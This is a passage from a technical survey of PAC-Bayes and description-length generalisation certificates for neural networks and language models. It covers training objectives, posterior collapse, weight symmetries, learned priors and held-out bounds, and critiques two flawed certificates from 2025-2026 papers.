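Dziugaite and Roy suspected that SGD finds good solutions only when a large region of nearly equally good solutions surrounds them. They also used the experiment to look for such a region, since a wide posterior with low training error is evidence of one. To check that the original network belonged to the region, they drew 10,000 networks from Q. On true labels, the original was closer to the centre of Q than any of the draws, with distance measured in posterior standard deviations. This test is easier to pass than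 it sounds. With 471,000 weights, a typical draw is about one standard deviation per weight from the centre, so the original could have been nearly that far away and still passed.

They also computed an alternative bound, based on a norm of the weights and Rademacher complexity. During ordinary training it became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data. Regularising the norm heavily enough to bring the bound below 100% left the training error at about 20% or more.

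Training on the bound matters a good deal. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports a baseline bound of 287.7% for a convolutional network with 390,410 weights that was not trained on the bound. The prior is centred on zero, and the posterior is as wide as it can be without reducing accuracy by more than 3%, much as in Langford and Caruana's method.

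### Better training objectives

The 2017 objective uses Pinsker's inequality, which is loose at the low error rates that neural networks reach. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) compared this objective with ones built on the quadratic form and on the bound of Thiemann and colleagues. They also tested Bayes by Backprop, a method by Charles Blundell and colleagues that minimises the loss plus KL(Q, P)/m times a factor chosen by trial.

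Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues worked on a harder task, with all ten digits and 60,000 training images. Their surrogate was the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. To keep this loss between 0 and 1, they treated any p below 0.00001 as 0.00001 and divided the loss by ln 100,000, about 11.5. Unlike Dziugaite and Roy, they skipped the ordinary training and started the posterior at the prior.

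The table shows results for priors centred on random weights. The fully connected network has two hidden layers of 600 units. Test errors are again those of the randomised predictor.

| Objective | Fully connected: certificate | Fully connected: test error | Convolutional: certificate | Convolutional: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinsker | 33.0% | 14.1% | 22.8% | 8.7% |
| Quadratic | 31.6% | 9.2% | 21.7% | 5.1% |
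| Thiemann | 32.8% | 7.3% | 22.0% | 4.0% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 55.2% | 2.9% | 36.5% | 1.5% |

The quadratic objective gives the best certificates, but only by about a point, while the test errors vary widely. Pinsker's form penalises a small KL divergence heavily and keeps the posterior too near the prior. With its parameter set optimally, the Thiemann bound equals the quadratic bound, so the difference between those two rows must come from training, which alternated between updating the parameter and the network.

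Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues got far better certificates, 2.8% and 1.6%, by training the prior on half of the images.

### When the surrogate loss pulls away from the error rate

Training minimises a bound on the surrogate loss, but the user wants a certificate for the error rate. Because the cross-entropy is divided by 11.5, an image to which the network gives the correct label with probability 0.4 has a loss of only 0.08, though it may count as a full error. The objective therefore gives mistakes too little weight relative to the KL divergence.

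García-Pérez and colleagues separated this problem from the looseness of the explicit forms. To remove the looseness, they differentiated the exact bound. Let U be the certificate, so that kl(t, U) = K. Differentiating both sides gives

change in U = [ a × (change in t) + (change in K) ] / b

a = ln( (1 − t)/(1 − U) ) − ln(t/U)

b = (1 − t)/(1 − U) − t/U

Once exact inversion has given U, a computer can calculate a gradient step. Pascal Germain and colleagues used the same method for linear classifiers in 2009, but García-Pérez and colleagues found that later researchers had overlooked it.

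Only the ratio 1/a, the weight that K receives relative to the training loss, matters for the direction of the step. On MNIST, the exact objective reached a surrogate loss of 0.058 and K = 0.052, and at these values the weight is 0.86. Pinsker's form would give K a weight of 1.55, the quadratic form 1.40 and the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin form 1.05, so all three weight the KL divergence too heavily.

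The error rate of the same randomised predictor was 20.7%, or 3.6 times its surrogate loss. García-Pérez and colleagues found that the two rose and fell almost in proportion during training. They therefore multiplied the gradient of the surrogate by a running estimate of this ratio and computed a from the error rate. At the values above, this reduces the weight of K from 0.86 to 0.37, so training can move the posterior much further from the prior.

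Another, older correction is to multiply the KL term in the objective by a coefficient η, usually below 1, which many researchers do because it seems to work. García-Pérez and colleagues explain this by noting that the gradient of every objective is a weighted sum of the same two gradients, one for the loss and one for K. At any given point, the right η makes the gradient of a poor objective point in the same direction as that of a good one, so a good minimum of one is a stationary point of the other. For instance, changing the quadratic form's weight from 1.40 to 0.86 requires an η of 0.61. They call the method KL modulating instead of the usual "KL attenuating" because the best η can exceed 1.

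The table shows the certificates for the error rate on MNIST, using the same fully connected architecture as before and priors centred on random weights.

| Objective | Trained on the surrogate | Surrogate rescaled to the error rate | Rescaled, with the best η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 42.5% | 34.5% | 31.5% |
| Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | 33.5% | 32.9% | 31.5% |
| Exact bound | 35.6% | 32.5% | 31.5% |

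The exact bound did worse than the refined form when trained on the surrogate. García-Pérez and colleagues attribute this to the refined form giving the KL term less weight. At the values in their results, the refined form gives the KL term more weight, as the figures above show, so the explanation is probably something else.

With the best η, the choice of objective no longer matters, as the argument implies. But Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already reached 31.5% with the plain quadratic objective, by searching over training settings and keeping the run with the best certificate for the error rate. The newer methods reduce the need for such a search to get a good result, but on this network they did not improve the best known certificate.

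The plain quadratic objective had a lower certificate for the surrogate loss in the later paper than in the earlier one (17.1% against 20.3%), but a higher certificate for the error rate (42.5% against 31.6%). A run with a better bound on the surrogate can have a much worse bound on the error rate, so users should compare runs by the error-rate bound.

### When the posterior collapses to the prior

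CIFAR10 is much harder than MNIST, and the objectives behave differently on it. García-Pérez and colleagues trained three small convolutional networks, again with priors centred on random weights. The certificates below come from objectives rescaled to the error rate. Random guessing gives an error of 90%.

| Layers | Weights | Quadratic | Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
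| 4 | 9,946 | 84.1% | 74.5% | 73.8% |
| 4 | 315,722 | 82.3% | 77.3% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 12,266 | above 90% | above 90% | 75.6% |

On the five-layer network, training with two of the objectives ended with a KL divergence of almost zero. Training had moved the posterior back to the prior, so the certificate described a network with random weights. The same thing happened with all the objectives on larger networks.

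The shape of the penalty makes such a collapse likely. Near K = 0 all the bounds grow like the square root of K, so the penalty rises fastest at the first departure from the prior. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.025, Pinsker's penalty is 1.0 point at a KL divergence of 0, 3.3 points at 100 and 4.6 points at 200. The first 100 units therefore improve the bound only if they reduce the training error by more than 2.3 points, while the next 100 need a reduction of only 1.3. If a small step away from the random weights doesn't reduce the error enough, gradient descent goes back, even when a larger step would have improved the bound. Training collapses sooner with objectives that penalise K too heavily, which fits the result for five layers.

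A user can recognise a collapse by a KL divergence near zero and an error rate at the level of guessing. If the prior was itself trained on data, the KL divergence can be near zero without a collapse, and the error rate is then low.

García-Pérez and colleagues presented these certificates in 2025 as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks on CIFAR10. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already certified networks with up to 15 layers on CIFAR10, with a best certificate of 16.7%, but they had trained their priors on 50% or 70% of the training set. The published version by García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernandez and Shawe-Taylor (2026), *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks*, limits the claim to bounds on the error rate with priors that do not depend on the data. The narrower claim is consistent with the earlier results, but the achievement is modest because the certificate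 is 73.8% and the network has fewer weights than there are training images.

They think it "very unlikely" that the current framework will explain why deep learning works so well, because the KL term grows with the number of weights, while the number of directions that matter to a network's predictions grows much more slowly. The 2017 MNIST results show that the KL term can grow slowly on an easy problem, but on CIFAR10 it grew fast enough to rule out the deep networks that people use.

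### Symmetries inflate the KL divergence

Many settings of the weights compute exactly the same function, but the KL divergence distinguishes between them. Part of the penalty therefore comes from differences that have no effect on predictions.

In the simplest case, swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their weights, does not change the network's output. A prior centred on zero treats all orders of the units alike, so a posterior spread evenly over them would make the same predictions with a smaller KL divergence. Dziugaite and Roy show that the saving is at most the logarithm of the number of equivalent arrangements. For one layer of 600 units that limit is ln 600!, or about 3,242, which would be substantial compared with a divergence of 5,144. But they saw no practical way to compute the divergence for so many arrangements.

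Centring the prior on the network's random starting weights breaks the symmetry between units. These weights already give every unit a different role, and SGD is unlikely to exchange those roles, so the prior has its units in the same order as the trained network. Dziugaite and Roy report that this prior gave much better bounds than one centred on zero.

Another symmetry comes from the most common type of hidden unit, the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 leaves the function unchanged. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, illustrate the effect with a network that has one hidden unit and two weights. Take a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each weight:

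- If both weights have posterior mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the KL divergence is 4.6.
- After rescaling by 10, the means are 10 and 0.1 and the standard deviations 1 and 0.01. The KL divergence is 54.1, although the randomised predictor is the same.

Increasing the rescaling factor can make the divergence arbitrarily large, so one searches for the factors that minimise it. Rescaling the posterior changes neither its training error nor its true error, and the PAC-Bayes bound holds for all posteriors at once, so the bound with the smallest divergence is valid and needs no extra share of δ.

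Rouchouse and colleagues prove that the best set of factors is unique when the prior is normal and centred on zero. Their algorithm finds it by adjusting one hidden unit at a time, using a formula for each adjustment. They tested it on fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and on a CIFAR10 network with about 5.2 million weights and 86% test accuracy. The KL divergence typically fell to about a quarter and the bound to about half, consistent with a penalty that grows with the square root of the divergence. This made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous.

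These bounds come from networks trained in the ordinary way, with a normal distribution placed around the weights afterwards. The rescaling algorithm should help less when a network is trained on the bound itself, because the objective already includes the KL divergence and gradient descent can rescale the weights. At an exact minimum, no rescaling could lower the divergence further. Real training stops short of that, so a final rescaling may still help.

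Ideally one would compare distributions over functions rather than over weights. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) restates the theorem that passing two distributions through the same function never increases the KL divergence between them, so a bound on functions would be at least as tight. But nobody knows how to compute it for a real network. Rouchouse and colleagues considered an intermediate description of a network, which consists of the products of weights along each path from input to output, together with the signs of the weights. Even then, the divergence has no usable formula, because products of normal variables are not normal and paths that share a weight are not independent.

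### When accuracy falls as the bound improves

With priors centred on random weights, the best certificate can belong to one of the worst networks. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues repeated their MNIST experiment with the KL term shrunk to a thousandth or less of its size during training, while the certificate still counted it in full. For the convolutional network the results were:

| Objective | KL term in training | Test error | Certificate |
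|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Full | 5.1% | 21.7% |
| Thiemann | Full | 4.0% | 22.0% |
| Quadratic | Shrunk | 3.1% | 28.2% |
| Thiemann | Shrunk | 2.2% | 32.4% |
| Bayes by Backprop | Shrunk | 1.1% | 49.7% |

Test error falls and the certificate rises from each row to the next, so choosing the network with the lowest certificate would mean choosing the one with the highest test error. Ordinary training without randomisation gave a test error of 0.9%.

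The same caution made SRM with the VC penalty choose classes that were too simple. The network with the lowest certificate had a training error of 5.4%, and the remaining 16 percentage points of its certificate came almost entirely from the KL divergence, so comparing such certificates mostly means comparing how far each posterior moved from a random starting point.

The certificate is a better guide when the KL divergence is small. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained more than 600 versions of a convolutional network on a tenth of the MNIST images, using trained priors and varying the prior variance, learning rates and other settings. The certificates rose and fell with the test errors of the randomised predictor, so the researchers could use the certificates to choose settings without holding out data for the purpose.

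Such a search is another case of SRM. Only settings that affect the prior need shares of δ, and these shares loosen the bound very little. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues calculate that, with 30,000 images for the bound, even 42 million combinations would add only ln(42,000,000)/30,000, or about 0.0006, to K.

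## Choosing the prior and checking a certificate

The KL divergence makes up most of a typical PAC-Bayes certificate for a neural network, and its size depends largely on the choice of prior. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* that keeping it small requires a prior that predicts where training will end up.

### Where to centre the prior

Suppose the prior and the posterior are normal distributions with the same variance σ² for every weight. The KL divergence then reduces to

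KL(Q, P) = ‖θ_Q − θ_P‖² / (2σ²)

where θ_Q and θ_P are the weights at the two centres.

As an invented example, take a network with 100,000 weights, σ = 0.03, and a randomised predictor that gets 2% of the training images wrong. The random starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.04, and training on 50,000 images shifts each weight by about 0.01, in a direction unrelated to its starting value. With δ = 0.05, exact inversion gives these certificates:

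| Centre of the prior | Typical distance per weight | KL divergence | Images in the bound | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.041 | 94,444 | 50,000 | 86.8% |
| Random starting weights | 0.010 | 5,556 | 50,000 | 16.2% |
| Weights after training on half the images | 0.001 | 56 | 25,000 | 3.2% |

With a prior centred on zero, the divergence includes the size of the starting weights. These weights contain no information about the data, so the prior can be centred on them instead, which removes that part. The divergence then depends on how far training moves the weights, and centring the prior on weights already trained on similar data removes most of that distance too. The last row assumes that training on the second half of the images moves each weight by only 0.001.

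The prior can be centred on a network pretrained on a similar data set, provided that set contains none of the examples used to compute the bound. Without such a network, the user has to use some of the training data to choose the prior.

### Spending data on the prior

The user trains the prior on some of the examples and computes the training error and K on the others. The posterior can still learn from all the examples, because the theorem covers every posterior. Splitting the examples this way makes m in the bound smaller.

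In 2003 John Langford and Avrim Blum asked which prior is best on average for someone who knows the data distribution. For bounds that are linear in the KL divergence, it is the average of the posteriors that the learner would produce from fresh training sets. Dziugaite and colleagues proved that a prior using part of the actual sample can give a better bound than even this ideal prior.

Their example adapts Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, in which noise from the training inputs accumulates in the weights. The learner passes once through 100 examples with a step size of 1/t, so the first example enters the weights at full strength and the last at a hundredth. The first 24 examples therefore cause 98% of the variance of the accumulated noise. A prior fixed without data can't anticipate it, and the paper puts the resulting bound at 110% or more. A prior that uses those 24 examples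 brings it down to about 15%. (The constants printed in the paper give about 32 to 36% and at most 12%. The 110% requires the noise added to the final weights to have variance 1 instead of 4. The ranking is the same either way.)

They also tested the idea on real networks, centring the posterior on the weights SGD found with the full training set and the prior on the weights from a run with only an initial portion of it. Both runs began with the same random weights and the same examples in the same order, which made their final weights much more alike. On MNIST, the best certificate for a small convolutional network was about 11%, against 46% in earlier work on the same architecture. Certificates became looser as the training error was pushed lower, which suggests that the last stretch of training moves the weights in ways the shorter run doesn't predict.

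Training on the bound itself, with a learned prior, worked better still. A 20-layer network on CIFAR10 reached a certificate of about 23% and a test error of about 20%, compared with an error of about 16% for the same network trained normally. Certificates kept improving until about 90% of the data was used to learn the prior. The best certificates of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 1.6% on MNIST and 16.7% on CIFAR10, also came from learned priors.

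### Learning the prior privately

In 2018 Dziugaite and Roy proposed a way to learn the prior from the same examples that appear in the bound. It relies on differential privacy, a condition under which changing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. A prior chosen under this condition depends so little on any one example that a correction to the bound is enough:

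K = [ KL(Q, P) + ln(4√m/δ) ] / m + ε²/2 + ε·√( ln(4/δ) / (2m) )

With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, setting ε = 0.1 adds a tolerable 0.0056 to K. Setting ε = 1 adds 0.506, so the certificate can't fall below about 40% even if the training error is zero.

Strong privacy is hard to combine with accurate training. Dziugaite and Roy used a noisy form of gradient descent whose long-run distribution is private. Their guarantee therefore depends on how close an actual run has come to that distribution, which is difficult to check for a large network.

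### Is it a train-test split in disguise?

García-Pérez and colleagues deliberately left learned priors out of their experiments. They argue that on tasks as hard as CIFAR10, using a learned prior amounts to a more complicated train-test split. To support this, they cite results from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, in which the posterior stayed very close to the learned prior and predicted no better than the prior did.

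The CIFAR10 figures from Dziugaite and colleagues fit this description. With 90% of the data used for the prior, 5,000 images remain for the bound. If the randomised predictor also got 20% of those wrong, a certificate of 23% would allow a KL divergence of only about 5. Nearly all the learning had gone into the prior, and the 5,000 images served mostly as a test set.

The data were also not used very efficiently. For a network with 20% error on 5,000 fresh images, an ordinary test-set calculation gives an upper bound of 21% on the true error. If an ordinary network trained on the other 45,000 images came close to the 16% error of full training, the same calculation would give a bound of about 17%.

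Yi-Shan Wu and colleagues replied to part of this objection in 2024 with a method called recursive PAC-Bayes. Normally the examples spent on the prior drop out of the final bound. Wu and colleagues keep them by splitting the posterior's error:

error of posterior = (error of posterior − γ × error of prior) + γ × error of prior

where γ lies between 0 and 1. The examples that the prior has not seen give a bound on the difference in brackets. This bound can be tight if the two predictors mostly make the same mistakes, because a shared mistake then counts only 1 − γ. The last term gets a PAC-Bayes bound of its own, relative to an earlier prior, and this one can use all the examples. The split can be repeated over many stages.

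For instance, with γ = 1/2, a certificate of 4% for the prior and a bound of 1.2% on the difference give 0.5 × 4% + 1.2% = 3.2% for the posterior. The early examples help to tighten the bound, so they are no longer wasted. This doesn't show that PAC-Bayes gives a tighter bound than a test set, because its bound still includes KL terms and a test-set bound has none.

### The held-out bound

Suppose a network gets 150 of 10,000 held-out images wrong, an error of 1.5%. The exact calculation looks for the largest true error at which 150 or fewer mistakes would still have a probability of 5%. The answer is 1.7%, so the user can certify 1.7% with 95% confidence. A simpler formula uses the same kl as the PAC-Bayes bound, with v held-out examples:

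kl(held-out error, T) ≤ ln(1/δ) / v

This gives 1.8%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 2.7%.

The calculation applies to the deployed network itself, whatever its size or training method. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' convolutional network had a test error of 0.9% on 10,000 images after ordinary training, which gives a certificate of 1.1%. Their best PAC-Bayes certificate for the same architecture is 1.6%, and it applies to a randomised predictor.

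As with hold-out selection earlier, picking the best of several models loosens the certificate only slightly. With 1,000 candidates, the certificate for an error of 1.5% rises to 2.1%. But the user has to fix the candidates before the test, so the calculation no longer applies once someone designs new models in response to the results.

A PAC-Bayes certificate is useful in that case because it holds for all posteriors at once, so the user can keep training, or change the training settings, and recompute it as often as they like.

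Scarce labels are the more commonly cited case, since withholding data then hurts accuracy, but the gain from PAC-Bayes can be small. With 2,000 labelled examples, a pretrained network as the centre of the prior, a training error of 3% and a KL divergence of only 5, the PAC-Bayes certificate is 5.3%. If 500 examples were held out instead and the error on them was 3%, the certificate would be 4.6%. PAC-Bayes is therefore tighter only if training without those 500 raises the held-out error above about 3.6%. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* compared the two approaches on one-dimensional problems with as few as 30 examples. PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with common test-set bounds but looser than the sharpest ones.

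The remaining use of a PAC-Bayes bound is to explain why a network has low error. Dziugaite and colleagues call a held-out bound useless for this purpose because it "merely certifies that a learned classifier generalizes". A PAC-Bayes bound relates low error to a measurable quantity, such as how little the weights move after the network has trained on a tenth of the data. For someone who only wants to bound one network's error, they recommend the held-out set.

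### A checklist

A certificate is only as good as the conditions behind it. The table lists what to check and how a breach tends to show.

| Check | Sign of a breach |
|---|---|
| The prior, or any structure in its place, does not depend on the data in the bound | The formula would give a low figure to a network that had memorised random labels |
| Every tuned choice that affects the prior has its share of δ | Someone searched over prior variances or starting weights, but the final formula contains the whole δ |
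| The loss is bounded | The certificate is for cross-entropy, with no lower limit on the predicted probabilities |
| The examples are independent and come from the source where the model will work | The count m includes augmented copies or neighbouring video frames, or errors after release exceed the certificate |
| The certificate belongs to the model in use | The certificate is for a randomised predictor, and the test error quoted beside it is for the ordinary network |
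| The figure beats guessing and the held-out bound | It exceeds 50% for two balanced classes or 90% for ten, or a few thousand labelled examples would certify less |

Errors in the top row are the easiest to make and the hardest to spot, because they may be inside a proof. A quick test is to apply the formula to a lookup table like the Memorize procedure, which fits every training set but fails on new inputs, so a valid bound must give it a poor certificate.

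### Two certificates that fail the test

Several works from 2025 and 2026 offer certificates for the deployed network itself, with no randomisation. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, reported them for 30 networks trained on ImageNet, some with more than 600 million weights. They divide the space of images into 200 cells and add a penalty that depends on how many training images fall into each. With randomly placed cells, the certificates range from 40% to 56%, while the test errors range from 12% to 30%. The certificates look informative, since guessing among a thousand categories gives an error of 99.9%.

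The penalty is 36.65 points for all 30 networks, because it depends only on the images and the cells. The lookup table would therefore get a certificate of 36.65%, although its true error on ImageNet would be about 99.9%. The theorem is meant to cover any model trained on the data, so it can't be right as stated.

The error is in the step of the proof that holds the trained model fixed and treats the training images in each cell as fresh draws. The model was fitted to those images, and a generalisation bound has to control this dependence. If the images were fresh, the proof would not need cells, and Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of about 0.1 points for 1.28 million images.

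The certificates also rank the networks purely by training error. The network with the lowest certificate, 40.1%, has a test error of 20.3%, while the network with the lowest test error, 11.8%, has a certificate of 42.2%.

The October 2026 paper *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* reports certificates of 8.8% to 9.4% for convolutional networks on MNIST whose test errors are near 1%. Its prior is a distribution over data sources instead of over weights. Updating this prior on the training data gives a posterior. Drawing a source from either the prior or the posterior and training a network on it gives a distribution over weights. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between the two weight distributions is at most the divergence between the prior and posterior over sources.

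That inequality is correct, but the larger divergence is infinite. Every source drawn from the posterior gives positive probability to the exact training images, while a source drawn from the prior gives them zero probability, with probability one, because the prior's base distribution is continuous. The paper replaces the infinite value with one computed after dividing the inputs into 256 cells. Coarsening cannot increase a KL divergence, so the result is only a lower bound on the infinite value and does not bound the divergence between the weight distributions.

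The penalty is again the same for all six networks, at 8.70 points. The cells divide up the inputs, so the labels don't affect the penalty. A network that had fitted random labels on MNIST would get a certificate of about 8.7%, even though its true error would be 90%.

### Two certificates built on disagreement

In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) give a valid argument that uses a surrogate, a second, simpler model trained so that a good bound is available for it. The network's error is at most the surrogate's error plus the rate at which the two models disagree, as with the stand-in that Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy used.

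Measuring the disagreement between the network and its surrogate requires fresh inputs that neither model was trained on, but no labels. If the surrogate is tuned to agree with the network on those inputs, the guarantee needs a union bound over the possible surrogates.

One kind of surrogate depends on only a small subset of the training examples, so the rest serve as a test set. The bound includes a penalty for choosing the subset, which follows the pattern of SRM, with subsets of size j sharing the weight 6/(π²(j + 1)²) equally. With 50,000 examples and a subset of 1,000, the penalty is 22.4 percentage points at δ = 0.05 in the square-root form that Bazinet and colleagues quote.

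For an 18-layer network on CIFAR10 with a test error of 5.8%, their certificate is 17.4%. Their approach suits cases where inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive. Even then, a small labelled set can give a tighter certificate, since 12 mistakes on 200 labelled images would be enough to certify an error below 10%.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, also published in October, avoid the separate bound for the surrogate. They split the training set into five parts and train a network on each combination of four. For each of these networks they build a nearest-neighbour classifier from the values in its last hidden layer. The certificate adds up three rates, each with its own margin:

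- the nearest-neighbour classifier's errors on the part left out of training,
- its disagreement with its own network on that part,
- the disagreement between that network and the deployed one, trained on everything, on unlabelled test images.

The proof uses only the held-out bound and the union bound, and it accounts for the choice of the best part and the number of neighbours. For a 50-layer network on CIFAR10, the rates are 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. The certificate is 12.4%, and the test error is 4.3%.

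The paper uses the nearest-neighbour classifier mainly to show how well the hidden layer separates the classes, but certification doesn't need it. The left-out part has labels, so one can count the network's own errors on it directly, and the resulting error rate can't exceed the sum of the first two rates. If the network got 5% of that part wrong, the certificate would be about 8%.

Göring and colleagues also certify classifiers built on pretrained networks, and say that this extends to distribution shift. The classifier with the best certificate on ImageNet, 23.1%, has a certificate of 43.0% on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs in the same categories. The 43.0% was computed from labelled ImageNet-V2 images, so it is a new certificate for a new source, and the 23.1% still covers only the original one. The gap between error and certificate is wider on ImageNet-V2, 5.5 points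 against 2.2, because there are about 2,000 test images instead of 10,000, though Göring and colleagues attribute it to the harder setting.

The table compares one certificate from each work with the exact held-out bound at 95% confidence. The held-out figures rely on the assumption that nobody used the benchmark's test images to choose the network.

| Work | Network and data | Test error | Certificate | Held-out bound | Proof |
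|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Than and Phan | 50 layers, ImageNet | 23.9% | 49.8% | 24.2% | Fails |
| *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes* | Largest convolutional network, MNIST | 0.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% | Fails |
| Bazinet and colleagues | 18 layers, CIFAR10 | 5.8% | 17.4% | 6.2% | Holds |
| Göring and colleagues | 50 layers, CIFAR10 | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.6% | Holds |

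## Certifying large language models by description length

Most PAC-Bayes certificates cover a randomised predictor, and a held-out bound needs examples that training did not use. A prior based on description length avoids both restrictions. As in SRM with one model per class, a model that takes b bits to write down in a code fixed in advance gets a prior probability of about 2^(−b), so a posterior that puts all its weight on that model has a KL divergence of about b·ln 2 from the prior. The approach suits language models because people usually adapt them from an existing base model, so they have to describe only the update, and a useful update can be very short.

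### Bits in place of VC dimension

Let class k contain every model that the code can describe in at most k bits. These classes are nested, so they form a structure in the sense of SRM, with the number of bits as the measure of capacity. Class k has fewer than 2^(k+1) members, and shattering d points requires at least 2^d models, so its VC dimension is at most k.

The length of the description also costs something. There are 2^b strings of b bits, so with weights of 2^(−b) the strings of a single length already use up the whole of δ. The user therefore has to divide δ among the lengths as well, just as SRM divides it among classes. If the length costs c extra bits, the penalty for a single model is

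penalty = √( [ (b + c)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ] / (2m) )

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) suggests equal weights for all lengths up to 2^72 bits, so c is 72. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) gives length b a weight of 1/b², so c is 2·log₂ b. These weights sum to 1.64, so strictly c should be 0.7 bits larger. Lamb and colleagues use the Elias delta code, a standard code for whole numbers.

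| Length of description | Zhou and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues | Lamb and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 72 | 13 | 11 |
| 10,000 bits | 72 | 27 | 20 |

The choice hardly matters for a description of 10,000 bits, but for one of 100 bits the extra 72 bits would raise the penalty by about a quarter.

### From image classifiers to language models

Zhou and colleagues started with ordinary compression software, which sets most of a trained network's weights to zero and rounds the rest to a few shared values. The description then consists of the positions of the remaining weights, the list of values, and which value each weight takes. They shortened the effective description further by using a posterior that adds normal noise to the remaining weights. This works because a little noise usually changes a network's predictions very little, so the exact weights carry irrelevant information,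 but it makes the predictor randomised. The result was the first non-vacuous certificate for ImageNet.

Lotfi and colleagues trained fewer numbers in the first place. They write the weights of the network as

θ = θ₀ + Pw

where θ₀ is the random starting point, P a fixed random matrix and w a short list of numbers. Training adjusts only w and a small set of levels to which its entries are rounded. Suppose w has 2,000 entries and five levels, and an entry takes two bits on average. The entries then take 4,000 bits, and the levels and their frequencies take another 137. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 17.0 percentage points, however many weights θ has. Lotfi and colleagues vary the length of w and keep the one with the best bound, which is SRM over the number of trainable directions.

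The table gives the certificates for the error rate, as Lotfi and colleagues report them, with priors that do not depend on the data.

| Data | Error from guessing | Zhou and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 46% | 11.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 91.6% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR10 | 90% | 100% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% |

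The 58.2% on CIFAR10 dates from 2022 and is lower than the 73.8% of García-Pérez and colleagues. So even their narrower claim to have the first non-vacuous certificate on CIFAR10 seems to hold only for networks trained by minimising the bound itself with normal posteriors.

Lotfi and colleagues wanted the bounds to explain generalisation as well as certify it. They found that networks compress less well when trained on images with shuffled pixels, and better when they start from a pretrained network, and that the bounds loosened and tightened accordingly. *Position* (2025) replies that a tight bound need not identify the cause of generalisation. If a compressed network has a high training error, the bound may mostly measure the quality of the compression and reveal little about the original network. The paper also reports that the KL term stays almost flat as the training set grows, although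 a good measure of complexity should reflect how the problem changes with more data. Neither point affects the validity of a certificate, and a flat KL term lets the penalty shrink as data is added. But certifying an error of at most 93.5% on ImageNet does little to explain why real networks get most images right.

Language models raise two further problems. Their usual loss, the negative log-probability of the next token (a word or part of a word), has no upper limit, and successive tokens of a text are not independent. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), from the same research group, addresses both. It limits the loss by mixing a small share α of a uniform guess into every prediction. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, no token gets a probability below 0.000002, so the loss is at most about 18.9 bits. To restore independence, it counts whole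 sequences of text as examples, which makes m much smaller than the number of tokens. A sequel, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), counts individual tokens instead.

The short description came from SubLoRA. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix, and SubLoRA generates the entries of those thin matrices from a short list w, as above. SubLoRA gave non-vacuous bounds on how often the model's top prediction for the next token is wrong, while LoRA alone gave vacuous ones.

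Compressing a model this much damages it, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) point out in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*. They leave the model unchanged and count the internal features that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, detects when the model processes text. If P features out of a dictionary of M are active, their complexity term is P·ln(eM/P). With 10,000 active features, a dictionary of 25,000 and 50,000 test sequences, this term adds about 44% of the range of the loss to the bound. But they fix both networks before drawing the test sequences, so there is only one model to certify and the bound needs no complexity term. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 0.5% of the range, and they concede that this bound would be tighter.

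### Rewards that a program can check

The most useful certificates so far are for fine-tuning, where most of the model's ability comes from the base model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to each prompt, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The prompts might be maths problems with known solutions or programming tasks with tests. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is the model's accuracy.

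Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived a lower bound on the true average reward. With m prompts, n sampled answers to each, and an update of b bits, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all updates at once:

true reward ≥ average reward − (1 + 1/√n)·√( [ b·ln 2 + 2·ln b + ln(2/δ) ] / (2m) )

The term 1 in the first bracket covers the difference between the m prompts and all prompts from the same source. The term 1/√n covers the difference between the n sampled answers and the model's average over all its possible answers. Each difference gets half of δ, which the union bound divides among the updates according to their description length. Sampling more answers per prompt shrinks only the second difference, so reducing the first requires more prompts. If rewards run from −1 to 1, the penalty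 doubles.

### Turning sampled text into a fixed function

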